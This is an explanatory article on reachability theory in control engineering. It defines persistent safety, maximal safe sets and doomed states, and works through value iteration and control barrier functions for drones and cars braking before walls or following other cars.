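# Why being safe now is not enough: persistent safety and trajectories in reachability theory

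## Safe now and safe forever: the basic definitions

Reachability theory is the part of control theory that studies which states a system can reach and which it can avoid, given the limits on what its controller can do. Engineers use it to judge the safety of robots, cars and aircraft. Its central idea is that a machine that has broken no rule so far may already be certain to break one, so judging its safety means considering what can still happen as well as what is happening now.

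A drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a wide wall 5 metres ahead, and its rotors can accelerate it by at most 10 metres per second squared in any direction. It has not hit anything yet, but it will crash whatever its controller does. After a quarter of a second of full braking, it would be about 30 centimetres from the wall and still closing at more than 17 metres per second, and swerving would not prevent the crash either. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for safe control, use a drone in this position as their example of a state that is unsafe although nothing has failed yet. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, make the general point that some states satisfy every constraint even though the system's dynamics make a later violation unavoidable.

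### States, actions and failure

The *state* of a system is everything about the system and its surroundings needed to predict what can happen next. For the drone, that means its position and velocity, and the position of the wall. Velocity is included because a drone hovering 5 metres from the same wall is in no danger. If the wall were the side of a moving truck, the state would also include the truck's velocity.

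An *action* is whatever the controller can set at each moment, such as the thrust of each rotor, and a *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The limits on actions matter a great deal. A drone with unlimited thrust could stop dead anywhere, and being safe now would then be nearly enough. If time runs in steps and nothing disturbs the system, the state xₖ at step k and the action uₖ together fix the next state:

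xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Here f is the dynamics, the physical laws that determine the next state from the current one. Applying f repeatedly from a starting state x₀ gives a *trajectory*, x₀, x₁, x₂, and so on. Real systems also face *disturbances*, influences the controller does not choose, such as wind or another vehicle.

The *failure set* contains the states that the designer decides the system must never enter, and the *constraint set* contains all the others. A *margin function* g assigns each state a number that is negative in the failure set and zero or positive in the constraint set, where it measures how far the state is from failure. For collisions, g is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a minus sign for points inside the obstacle. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, subtracts a required clearance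 from this distance, so g = 0 when the robot is exactly that far from the obstacle.

This kind of margin depends only on geometry, so the hovering drone and the speeding drone, each 5 metres from the wall, have the same margin.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Safe" can mean at least three things, and most confusion on the subject comes from sliding between them.

- **Safe now:** g(x₀) ≥ 0. The system is outside the failure set at this moment.
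- **Safe for N steps:** some policy keeps g ≥ 0 at x₀, x₁, and so on up to x_N.
- **Safe forever:** some policy keeps g ≥ 0 at every step, without end. This is *persistent safety*.

A state that is safe forever is safe for any number of steps N, and a state that is safe for N steps is safe now. The reverse is not true in either case. As N grows, the set of states that are safe for N steps shrinks or stays the same. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the theory to ecosystems, uses these sets as increasingly close overestimates of the set of states that are safe forever.

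A state can be safe for every finite number of steps N without being safe forever. Suppose the controller first picks a whole number of any size, and a timer then counts down from that number to zero, at which point the system fails. To survive a million steps, the controller can pick two million, but the system eventually fails whatever number it picks.

*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) constructs a one-dimensional system with the same defect: some states can be kept safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, under a control law that depends on that number, but no state can be kept safe forever. The paper also shows that this cannot happen if, from some N onwards, the pairs of states and actions that allow N more safe steps form a compact set (in ordinary Euclidean space, one that is closed and bounded). This condition always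 holds when there are finitely many states and actions, as in any digital computation, and the set of remaining states then stops shrinking after finitely many rounds. A computer can therefore find the forever-safe states of such a system by removing bad states until none are left.

### This policy, or some policy

The words "some policy" in the definitions above mean that a state can be persistently safe even if the current policy leads to a crash. Suppose a drone is drifting slowly towards a distant wall under a controller that ignores walls. It will crash under that policy, but its current state is still persistently safe because a better controller could turn it away.

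*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. The largest feasible set contains the states from which at least one policy never violates it, so it includes every policy's own feasible set.

Control engineers call the largest feasible set the *maximal safe set* (M from here on). It contains all states from which some policy keeps the system safe forever. A state outside both the failure set and M is a *doomed state*. Robot navigation researchers call it an inevitable collision state when the failure is a collision.

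The two claims also need different evidence. One safe policy is enough to show that a state is in M, but showing that a state is doomed requires ruling out every policy. Even a thousand crashes under the same bad controller don't do that. Membership of M means only that the system can be kept safe from that state. The system may still fail if its controller doesn't follow a safe policy.

We look for the largest safe set because small ones are easy to find but nearly useless. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot among fixed obstacles can stay safe by never moving, and that early self-driving prototypes sometimes settled for the off-ramp when they could not secure a safe merge onto a busy highway, which kept them safe but did not take them where anyone wanted to go.

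### Why one step is enough

Checking persistent safety directly would mean checking infinitely many future moments. A property called controlled invariance avoids this. A set of states is *controlled invariant* if, from every state in the set, some action leads to a next state also in the set. A policy that always picks such an action keeps the system in the set forever.

The maximal safe set M is controlled invariant. To prove this, let x₀ be any state in M. By definition, there are actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … whose trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … never enters the failure set. The part of this trajectory from x₁ onward also never enters the failure set, so x₁ is in M, and u₀ is an action that keeps the system in M. Since x₀ could have been any state in M, every state in M has such an action.

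M is also the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure states. If S is any such set, then from each state in S some policy stays in S forever and so avoids failure forever, which puts that state in M. Every such S therefore lies inside M, and M lies inside the constraint set. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) uses the same argument for a disease model in which failure means running out of intensive-care capacity. A doomed state in that model would be one where beds are still free but infections have gone too far for any permitted measure to keep them free.

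Bertsekas proved that the result also holds for systems with disturbances, where an uncertain quantity can take any value in a known range. If some value could push the system out of M after a supposedly safe action, later values could then force a failure, so the action would not have been safe.

The definition of M allowed a different policy for each starting state, but by the proof, a single policy works for all of them. This policy assigns to each state in M one action that keeps the system in M. It depends only on the current state, not on the time or on earlier states.

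Invariance also removes the need to check each future step separately. An engineer only has to show that a set contains no failure states and that every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set. By induction, a system that starts in the set can then stay there forever, so the engineer doesn't have to simulate its future. Most of the hard work in this field is finding such a set.

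The proof also shows where safety is lost. Every action from a doomed state leads to failure or to another doomed state, so no later action can restore safety. Without disturbances, a system that starts in M can leave it only by taking a particular action while a safe one is still available. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term "critical set" for these pairs of a state from which failure can still be avoided and an action that makes it unavoidable. A *safety filter*, which monitors proposed actions and replaces those that would give up persistent safety, needs to intervene only on these pairs.

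### Why "forever", when missions end

No drone flies forever, but Hsu and colleagues use an infinite horizon because a mission usually extends further into the future than the robot can plan or predict.

A controller that plans three seconds ahead and accepts any plan free of collisions for those three seconds may accept one that ends at high speed, one metre from a wall. When it plans again, it may find no acceptable plan. Planning further ahead delays this problem but requires more computation, and, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes, a finite horizon alone certifies nothing about what comes after it. Requiring each plan to end inside a controlled invariant set solves the problem, because a safe continuation always exists from there.

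Designers must define failure carefully when safety has to last forever. A battery-powered drone cannot hover indefinitely, so the designer has to count a drone resting on the ground as safe. The maximal safe set then excludes every state with too little charge left to land. For a short mission of known length, "safe for N steps" may be a good enough standard, and it permits more states.

A safety guarantee covers a specified kind of failure, under specified operating conditions and a specified model of the system. If the wind is stronger than the model allows, the guarantee no longer applies. Hsu and colleagues call it a fundamental misinterpretation to read safety guarantees as promises of absolute safety.

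### One idea, many names

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent, and "safe set" is the most confusing term. In control papers it usually means a controlled invariant set that contains no failure states. Yu and colleagues use it for the constraint set, as does *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023). A reader who applies the control meaning to those papers will wrongly conclude that the speeding drone is safe forever.

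"Feasible" is nearly as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues call a state feasible if it is safe forever. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025), a paper on robot arms, calls a state feasible if it is within its limits now and "viable" if it is safe forever. The same symbol, S with a subscript f, denotes the largest feasible set in the paper by Yu and colleagues and the constraint set in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026).

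| Work | States that are safe now | States that are safe forever | Safe values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | constraint set | maximal safe set, viability kernel | g ≥ 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | safe set | largest feasible set | h ≤ 0 |
| Ganai and colleagues | safe set | optimal feasible set | h = 0, with h never negative |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | safe state set | persistent safety set | h ≤ 0 |
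| *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* | feasible set | viable set, safe set | no single margin |

The names in the third column all refer to the same idea, with some adjustment where chance is involved. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) describes the viability kernel in another way, as all the states outside the backward reachable set (the states from which failure is unavoidable).

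Setting g = −h converts the signs in the last column. The condition "h at most zero" becomes "g at least zero", and the largest h along a trajectory equals minus the smallest g. The smallest g along a trajectory under the safest possible policy is the *safety value function*, which is at least zero exactly on the maximal safe set.

### Where the idea came from

Eftekharinasab and Horidko (2024), in *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem*, trace early results on sets that a moving system never leaves to Bouligand in 1932, and credit Mitio Nagumo with the first necessary and sufficient conditions, in 1942. Nagumo studied differential equations with no controller. His theorem applies to a closed set of points. Its condition is that moving from any point in the set for a very short time, at the velocity the equation gives there, ends in the set or only negligibly far outside it. Interior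 points always meet this condition, so it only has to be checked on the boundary, where the velocity must not point outwards.

Nagumo wrote his paper in German. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* because engineers now use it to design safety-critical controllers.

Researchers added control and uncertainty around 1970. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked how feedback can hold a system in a specified region despite disturbances. Such work covered only a finite period until Bertsekas removed that restriction in 1972. His 1972 paper uses "strongly reachable" for a set the system can stay in, which can mislead modern readers, who would call it a controlled invariant set.

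The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin came to the same structure from economics and the social sciences, where nobody can write down a single law of motion or a reliable forecast. Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, therefore allowed many possible velocities in each state and proposed selecting the trajectories that respect the constraints at every instant, instead of the one that minimises a cost. In Aubin's account, a system can keep its current control until it reaches the boundary of the permitted region. It then faces a crisis and has to find a new control or enlarge the region, or else its trajectory "dies". This rule works for the drone only if the region is the maximal safe set, because at the boundary of the constraint set the drone is already touching the wall.

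Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, took up the idea much later. Its usual safety methods limit expected total cost. In 2022, Yu and colleagues adopted the stricter standard from control for systems without randomness, under the name "persistent safety". A year later, Ganai and colleagues extended the approach to systems with randomness. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) treats persistent safety as background material and uses the term alongside "viability kernel". It estimates the kernel from recorded data by working up from regions that are safe for a finite number of steps.

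## A car braking before a wall: finding the states already lost

A car driving straight at a wall is about the simplest system that can be safe now but unable to stay safe, and a few lines of algebra solve it exactly. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The driver can accelerate, or brake at any rate up to a, but cannot steer or reverse. The margin is d, so the car fails when d is negative. A car that stops with its bumper just touching the wall has a margin of zero and still counts as safe.

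### The braking distance

Under full braking, the speed falls steadily from v to zero over v/a seconds. The average speed is v/2, so the car covers v²/(2a) metres. If it has at least that much room, it stops in time and can stay parked forever.

With less room, no policy helps. Whatever the driver does, the speed t seconds from now is at least v − at, so after v/a seconds the car has travelled at least as far as it would have under full braking. This comparison rules out every policy at once. The car is therefore persistently safe if and only if

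v² ≤ 2ad

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s², the car needs 56.25 metres to stop. If the wall is only 40 metres away, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but even under full braking it will reach the wall after about 1.7 seconds, still moving at about 16 m/s. If it has been holding a steady 30 m/s, the crash became unavoidable, with no visible change, when the car passed the 56.25-metre mark about half a second ago.

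Braking is still worth doing, because without it the car hits the wall at 30 m/s, with about three and a half times as much energy. The failure set includes both crashes, so "doomed" means only that some failure is certain. From states outside the largest feasible set, the learning method of Yu and colleagues still looks for the actions that minimize the worst violation.

The distance at which the car becomes doomed grows with the square of its speed:

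| Speed | Time needed to stop | Doomed if closer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.25 s | 6.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 25 m |
| 30 m/s | 3.75 s | 56.25 m |
| 40 m/s | 5 s | 100 m |

LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, derives the same curve for a particle of unit mass pushed by at most one unit of force. At zero speed, the region contains only the obstacle. At higher speeds, it extends farther on the side from which the particle approaches. A particle that has already passed the obstacle is safe from it at any speed.

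In two or three dimensions, the doomed region can have a very different shape from the obstacle. A robot that can swerve can avoid a small obstacle that a car on rails would hit. By contrast, LaValle describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors where it cannot turn round. Every state inside the cave is then doomed, however far the plane is from the nearest rock, and so is every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering.

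Whether a state is safe also depends on the braking deceleration a. At 60 metres and 30 m/s, the car needs 7.5 m/s² to stop in time, so it is safe if its brakes can manage 8 m/s² and doomed if they can manage only 7. A controller that assumes dry-road braking on a wet road will classify some doomed states as safe, even if it measures distance and speed perfectly.

### How much room is left

The inequality gives a yes or a no. The safety value function V gives a number, the largest minimum margin that any policy can achieve from the present onwards:

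V(s) = max over policies of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of margin(sₜ) ]

Here s is the current state and sₜ is the state t steps or seconds later. For the car, the distance never increases, so the smallest margin is the distance left when it stops. Full braking makes that as large as possible, which gives

V = d − v²/(2a)

At 60 metres and 30 m/s, V is 3.75 metres, the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. At 40 metres it is −16.25, so the car needed to be 16.25 metres further back. V is at least zero exactly when v² ≤ 2ad, so checking its sign is the same test as before. V can also serve as a barrier function, which limits how fast a controller may reduce the safety margin at each instant.

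*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* works through this example for a robot that can also back away from the wall, in which case V is d. For the car, the gap between the margin and V is the braking distance, which depends on the speed and not on where the wall is. In any system, this gap is never negative, because V is a minimum over times that include the present. The dissertation therefore trains neural networks to predict only the gap, forces the prediction to be non-negative, and subtracts it from the measured distance to obstacles. Because this subtraction cannot raise the measured distance, even a large network error cannot make a state inside a known obstacle look safe.

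V measures safety because it uses the minimum margin over time. Suppose one drive has margins of 40, 25, 12, 3 and −1 metres at successive seconds, and another has 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4. The first drive ends in the wall but has the larger sum, 79 against 30, because its large early margins outweigh the negative one. An average has the same problem. The minimum is −1 for the first drive and 4 for the second, and no margin at another time can offset the crash. Over an infinite future, the sum also grows without limit for a car parked 4 metres from the wall, while the minimum stays at 4.

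Checking only the final moment doesn't work either. If the wall were a thin fence, a car could break through it and be clear of it by the time of the check. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the continuous-time theory, therefore distinguishes two sets. The *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the system cannot avoid being in the failure set exactly when the horizon ends. The *backward reachable tube*, which is the one needed to check safety, contains the states from which the system cannot avoid being in the failure set at some time within the horizon.

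### A recursion for the worst moment

For most systems nobody can write V down as a formula. A recursion makes it possible to compute V step by step. The smallest margin along a trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is lower. The present action cannot change the margin now, so the best it can do is lead to the next state with the highest value. Therefore

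V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The same equation, with the same sign convention, appears in *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters that work across different robots. Yu and colleagues use the opposite convention, so they swap the minimum and the maximum. When an opponent or a disturbance also acts on the system, a minimum over its possible actions goes inside the maximum.

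If we added up the margins instead of taking the smallest, the value would obey a recursion of the same shape, with "margin(s) plus" in place of the minimum. Every step would then contribute to the value, whereas the minimum depends only on the worst moment, which counts fully whether it comes at the next step or a thousand steps later.

The recursion also yields a policy of choosing the action whose next state has the highest value. V never decreases under that policy, so a system that starts with V at zero or above never fails. This restates the controlled invariance of the maximal safe set in terms of V.

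### Value iteration by hand

The recursion defines V in terms of itself, so it needs a starting guess. *Value iteration* starts with V₀ = margin and applies the recursion again and again:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions of Vₖ(next state) }

After k rounds, Vₖ(s) is the best minimum margin over the next k steps. The states safe for k steps are those with Vₖ ≥ 0.

In this example, a car's distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v, are whole numbers. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, but never below zero, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. Failure again means d < 0. One possible state is d = 2 and v = 3, written (2, 3).

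- **V₀ = 2.** The margin is the distance. The car has hit nothing.
- **V₁ = 0.** The new speed can be 2, 3 or 4, which leaves a distance of 0, −1 or −2. The best of these is 0, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. The state is safe for one step.
- **V₂ = −1.** The best next state is (0, 2). From there the speed can fall only to 1, which takes the car to −1, so V₁(0, 2) = −1. The other two next states are already in the wall and have lower values.
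- **V₃ = −1.** After two steps of braking the car is at (−1, 1). It can then stop where it is, so looking further ahead makes the value no worse.

The state passes a check of the present and a one-step lookahead, and fails a two-step lookahead. The same calculation for a few other states gives:

| State (d, v) | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | safe |
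| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | safe |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | doomed |
| (5, 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 | doomed |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | safe |

We can check the last column of numbers with a formula. Under the hardest braking, the car moves by v − 1, then v − 2, and so on down to 1, a total of v(v − 1)/2. So V = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is 2 − 3 = −1 for (2, 3). The formula also satisfies the recursion. Braking by 1 leaves V unchanged, because the remaining braking distance falls by exactly the distance the car moves. Holding speed or accelerating never raises V.

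The braking distance here is a little less than the v²/2 that the continuous formula gives for a = 1, because the integer car slows down before it moves.

Once the values are computed, a safety filter needs to check only one step ahead. At (10, 3), where V is 7, the driver may even accelerate, which leads to (6, 4), where V is 0. From (6, 4), braking leads to (3, 3), where V is also 0, but holding speed leads to (2, 4), where V is −4. The filter would therefore let the driver choose at (10, 3) and force braking at (6, 4).

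Hsu and colleagues warn that a calculation in discrete steps must also rule out failures between the steps. A car that enters the wall during a step is still inside it at the end of that step, so the calculation detects the collision. But a car moving 3 units per step could be in front of a thin fence at one step and beyond it at the next, and value iteration would miss the collision.

Value iteration needs far more computation with each added state variable. With a hundred grid values for distance and a hundred for speed, the table has 10,000 entries. Six variables at the same resolution would need a trillion entries. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of this method for general nonlinear systems at about six continuous state variables.

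### Why the starting guess matters

V is not the only function that satisfies the recursion. For the integer car, the equation still holds if we subtract 5 from every value. At (2, 3), for example, both sides are then −6. The new values describe a driver who keeps 5 units further from the wall, and we cannot tell from the equation alone that the extra distance is unnecessary.

*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of the recursion that labels each state-action pair safe or unsafe. It proves that one solution labels everything unsafe, and that every other solution marks out a controlled invariant set that contains no failures and that the system cannot enter from outside. The shifted values for the integer car fit this description, since the car cannot regain braking room it has lost. A wrong solution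 to the exact equation can therefore only be too cautious.

Starting value iteration from the margin avoids the overcautious solutions. Any solution W is at most the margin everywhere, because the recursion takes a minimum with the margin. Each round preserves this order, so if W is at most Vₖ everywhere, it is also at most Vₖ₊₁ everywhere. The values therefore decrease without dropping below any solution, and if they settle on a solution, it is the largest one, V. If value iteration started from V − 5 instead, it would stay there, because V − 5 is also a solution.

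Learning values from experience is harder because a neural network cannot start from exact values at every state. Castellano and colleagues found that adding examples known to be safe helped keep their network from converging to the solution in which every state is unsafe. Many learning methods instead use a discount factor just below 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that this makes the solution unique but gives the true V only in the limit as the factor approaches 1.

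### When to stop

Each round of value iteration shrinks the candidate safe set by removing the states that fail one step later than those removed in the previous round. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) studies this process for linear systems with uncertain dynamics and no control choices left to make. Its stopping test also works for systems with control. If a round removes nothing, the next round starts from the same set and removes nothing either, so the remaining states are exactly those that can be kept safe forever.

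For the integer car, the value at speed v settles after v − 1 rounds, so if the top speed is 40, 39 rounds settle every state. With no top speed, no finite number of rounds settles every state. At speed 11, the car needs 55 units of room to stop. With 54, it passes every lookahead of up to nine steps but fails at ten.

The same happens with the real car when the horizon is measured in seconds. At 30 m/s, a controller that checks one second ahead accepts any distance of at least 26 metres, because the car travels that far in the first second of full braking. Checking two seconds ahead raises the threshold to 44 metres, and three seconds raises it to 54. At 3.75 seconds, the time the car needs to stop, the threshold reaches 56.25 metres, and extending the horizon further doesn't change it. A finite check therefore proves this car safe forever if the horizon is at least the stopping time.

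Stopping the computation too early leaves states in the set from which the car cannot avoid the wall. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) points out that this is a general weakness of working inwards from the constraint set, because the process may never finish and the intermediate sets are usually not invariant.

 

*Computing control invariant sets is easy* describes how to work outwards instead, from a small set that is already invariant. For the integer car, start with the states where it is parked in front of the wall. The first round adds every state outside the wall with speed 1, the next adds speed 2 with at least 1 unit of room, and the next adds speed 3 with at least 3. Every intermediate set is invariant, so an engineer who stops early gets a set that is too small but contains no doomed states.

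### When finite horizons add up to forever

For both cars, a state that is safe for every finite number of steps is also safe forever. That is not true of the countdown timer described earlier, whose starting number the controller picks.

Value iteration gives the wrong value for the starting state in this example. Let the margin be 1 before failure and −1 afterwards. After k rounds, a countdown with n steps left has the value −1 if n is at most k, and 1 otherwise. The starting state always has a successor with the value 1, the countdown with k + 1 steps left, so its value stays at 1 in every round, although its true value is −1. In the limit, every countdown has the value −1 while the starting state still has 1, and these values don't satisfy the recursion. This is why the argument that value iteration finds the largest solution needed the condition that the values converge to a solution.

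The problem comes from the order in which the horizon and the policy are chosen. If the horizon is chosen first, the policy can depend on it, so there may be a surviving policy for every horizon but no single policy that survives them all. Once the policy is fixed, the order no longer matters, because a trajectory that avoids failure for every finite number of steps avoids it forever. The systems of Wang and Axehill leave no choices to a controller, so they cannot have this problem.

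A car with a fault illustrates the missing condition. It stands 1 metre from the wall, and the driver must pick one constant speed, above zero and at most 1 m/s, and keep it forever. To last N seconds, the driver can pick any speed up to 1/N. This range shrinks as N grows, but it is never empty. However, no allowed speed lies in every range, so the car cannot stay safe forever. If the driver could pick zero, that speed would work for every N, and the car would be safe forever.

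The condition from Bertsekas rules out such gaps. It requires the pairs of states and actions that allow n more safe steps to form a compact set once n is large enough. The proof starts, like the faulty car example, with a state that is safe for every finite number of steps. For each n, some action uₙ allows n more safe steps. Because the sets are compact, the actions u₁, u₂, u₃, … have a limit point u, which means that some of them come arbitrarily close to u however far along the sequence one starts. An action that allows n more safe steps also allows any smaller number, so for each n, all the later actions in the sequence belong to the set for n. That set is closed, so u belongs to it too.

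The single action u therefore works for every horizon. It leads to a state that is also safe for every finite number of steps, so the same argument gives the next action. Repeating this produces a trajectory that never fails.

The argument is simpler when each state has finitely many actions. If the system can stay safe from a state for any finite number of rounds, at least one action must work for infinitely many of those horizons, and therefore for all the shorter ones too. The integer car has three actions per state, so if it can stay safe for every finite horizon, it can stay safe forever, even without a top speed. Without a top speed, though, no single number of rounds is enough to determine which states are safe forever.

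For continuous systems, Bertsekas shows that the condition holds when the constraint set and the set of actions are compact, the dynamics are continuous, any disturbance is added to the next state, and some state survives each finite horizon. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) proves a similar result for controllers that switch between modes: if the constraint set is compact, the maximal controlled invariant set is exactly what remains after all rounds of removal.

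Continuity matters as well as compactness. Suppose the driver of the faulty car may pick zero, but doing so makes the brakes fail and the car roll into the wall at once. The permitted speeds now form a compact set, but zero is still not among the speeds that allow N safe seconds, so the driver can again stay safe for any finite time but not forever.

A compact set of possible actions also ensures that some policy achieves the best value. Suppose the brakes can reach any rate below 8 m/s², but not 8 itself. At 30 m/s and 56.25 metres from the wall, harder braking brings the final margin arbitrarily close to zero, but the margin is always negative. The best value is then zero only as a limit that no policy reaches, and a controller that classifies values of zero or more as safe would accept a state from which the car must hit the wall. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for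 Real-Time Robot Navigation* avoids this by assuming that the set of possible actions is compact.

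## A car following another car: a rule for each instant

A controller can act only on the present state. The computer in a car measures the gap ahead and the speeds, sets the brakes, and repeats this a fraction of a second later. Safety is defined by a trajectory that never ends, but a check at one instant is enough if the quantity checked already reflects the future, as the braking distance does.

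Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows behind slower traffic, is the standard example of this approach. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) lists it among the automotive applications, along with lane keeping and tyre slip control.

### From the boundary to the interior

Let h be a smooth function of the state, and consider the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0. Its boundary is where h(x) = 0. Nagumo's condition says that a system moving according to dx/dt = f(x) can never leave this set if and only if

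dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

Here ∇h, the gradient of h, must be nonzero on the boundary, and f must be regular enough that only one trajectory starts from each state. The condition means that h must not be falling when it reaches zero. If the system has a controller, at least one available action must meet the condition at each boundary point.

Nagumo's condition requires nothing in the interior. A controller could therefore head for the boundary at full speed and change its action only on arrival, when a small delay or modelling error would carry the system across. A *control barrier function* avoids this by restricting the controller earlier. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) requires that in every state of the set, some action satisfies

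dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, this is Nagumo's condition again. In the interior, h may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero. If α(h) = h per second, for example, then h(t) is at least h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero.

Hsu and colleagues trace control barrier functions to work by Peter Wieland, which Aaron Ames and others later refined. An important refinement was to allow safety to decline. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014), Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada point out that the conventional condition was stricter than necessary, because it never let a system move closer to the boundary, even from far away. They used a function B that grows without limit near the boundary, and let it rise at a rate of up to γ/B, for a positive constant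 γ. If B = 1/h, this is the condition above with α(h) = γh³.

### Which function to check

Suppose the lead car drives at a constant 20 m/s and the follower at 30 m/s. The follower can brake at up to 5 m/s². The gap between the cars is d, and the closing speed w is 10 m/s. A collision means d < 0.

The obvious choice is h = d. Then dh/dt = −w, which is −10 whatever the driver does, because the follower's acceleration does not appear in the formula and braking takes time to change the closing speed. With α(h) = h per second, the condition is d ≥ 10. At 11 metres every action satisfies it, including accelerating, and at 9 metres no action does, so the rule does not directly limit braking.

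The condition can also hold when a collision is unavoidable. If the follower is travelling at 40 m/s and closing at 20 m/s, it needs a gap of at least 40 metres to slow to the lead car's speed without hitting it. At a gap of 30 metres, the condition holds for every action even though a collision is already certain.

A better function subtracts the distance that the follower would lose under full braking:

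h = d − w²/(2·5)

Seen from the lead car, the follower is a car braking before a wall, so this is the safety value function from that example with the gap and closing speed in place of the distance and speed. (When the follower is not closing in, the second term drops out.) If b is the follower's present braking, then dw/dt = −b, and

dh/dt = −w + (w/5)b

The derivative of h now depends on the car's action, its braking rate b. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, dh/dt = −10 + 2b, and with α(h) = h per second the rule requires b ≥ (10 − h)/2. At a gap of 15 metres, h is 5 and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 10 metres, h is 0 and it must brake at the full 5 m/s². At 30 metres, h is 20 and the driver may accelerate at up to 5 m/s², so the rule does not interfere with normal driving.

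The choice of α determines how early braking begins. The table gives the least braking allowed at a closing speed of 10 m/s, with a dash where the driver need not brake. Its last column shows a controller that intervenes only at h = 0.

| Gap | h | α(h) = h | α(h) = 2h | Only at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | – | – | – |
| 20 m | 10 m | – | – | – |
| 15 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | – | – |
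| 12 m | 2 m | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | – |
| 10 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

If α were zero everywhere, h could never fall, and the follower would have to brake at 5 m/s² even with the lead car half a kilometre ahead.

Ames and colleagues simulated a more realistic version. Their lead car held 50 km/h, and the follower, whose target speed was 86 km/h, started 100 metres behind. The follower had to keep a gap in metres of at least half its speed in km/h, which is the distance it travels in 1.8 seconds. For comfort, its acceleration and braking were not to exceed 0.3 g, about 2.9 m/s².

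Ames and colleagues first used h = d − 1.8v, where d is the distance to the car ahead and v is the follower's speed. Braking affects this function because it changes v. The car kept its distance but broke the force limits, which the controller had not taken into account. At the boundary, where h = 0, a car travelling at 24 m/s with a closing speed of about 10 m/s must brake at 5.6 m/s² to keep h from falling, which is nearly twice the comfort limit. They then added a barrier function that also subtracted the distance lost while braking at 0.3 g, and imposed the force limits directly. The car now met every limit, but it braked earlier and followed at a greater distance.

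### Two ways to intervene

A barrier function is one way to build a safety filter. Hsu and colleagues describe every safety filter as having three parts: a monitor that checks the action proposed by the driver or the main controller, an intervention scheme that changes the action if necessary, and a *fallback policy* that can keep the system safe from then on. The filter might never use the fallback policy in full. It only has to make sure that the policy would still work after the next action.

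This division lets engineers design the main controller without considering safety. If the filter uses the maximal safe set, the division does not reduce performance, because the filter blocks only actions that would make failure unavoidable.

The simplest intervention is to switch to the fallback policy at the last moment, as the filter for the whole-number car did. This gives the driver the most freedom, but the correction is abrupt. Hsu and colleagues add that the filter can switch on and off rapidly at the edge of the safe set if the controller keeps trying to leave it. In the cruise-control example, drag adds a little to full braking, so h rises just above zero and the filter releases the brakes. The driver then closes in, and the filter brakes again.

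The alternative is to make the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition at each instant:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where u_task is the proposed action and u must stay within the system's limits. In many vehicle and robot models, the rate of change of the state is linear in u apart from a term that does not involve u. The condition is then linear in u as well, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control update. With only one pedal force to choose, the solution is simple: apply the driver's braking or the required braking, whichever is greater.

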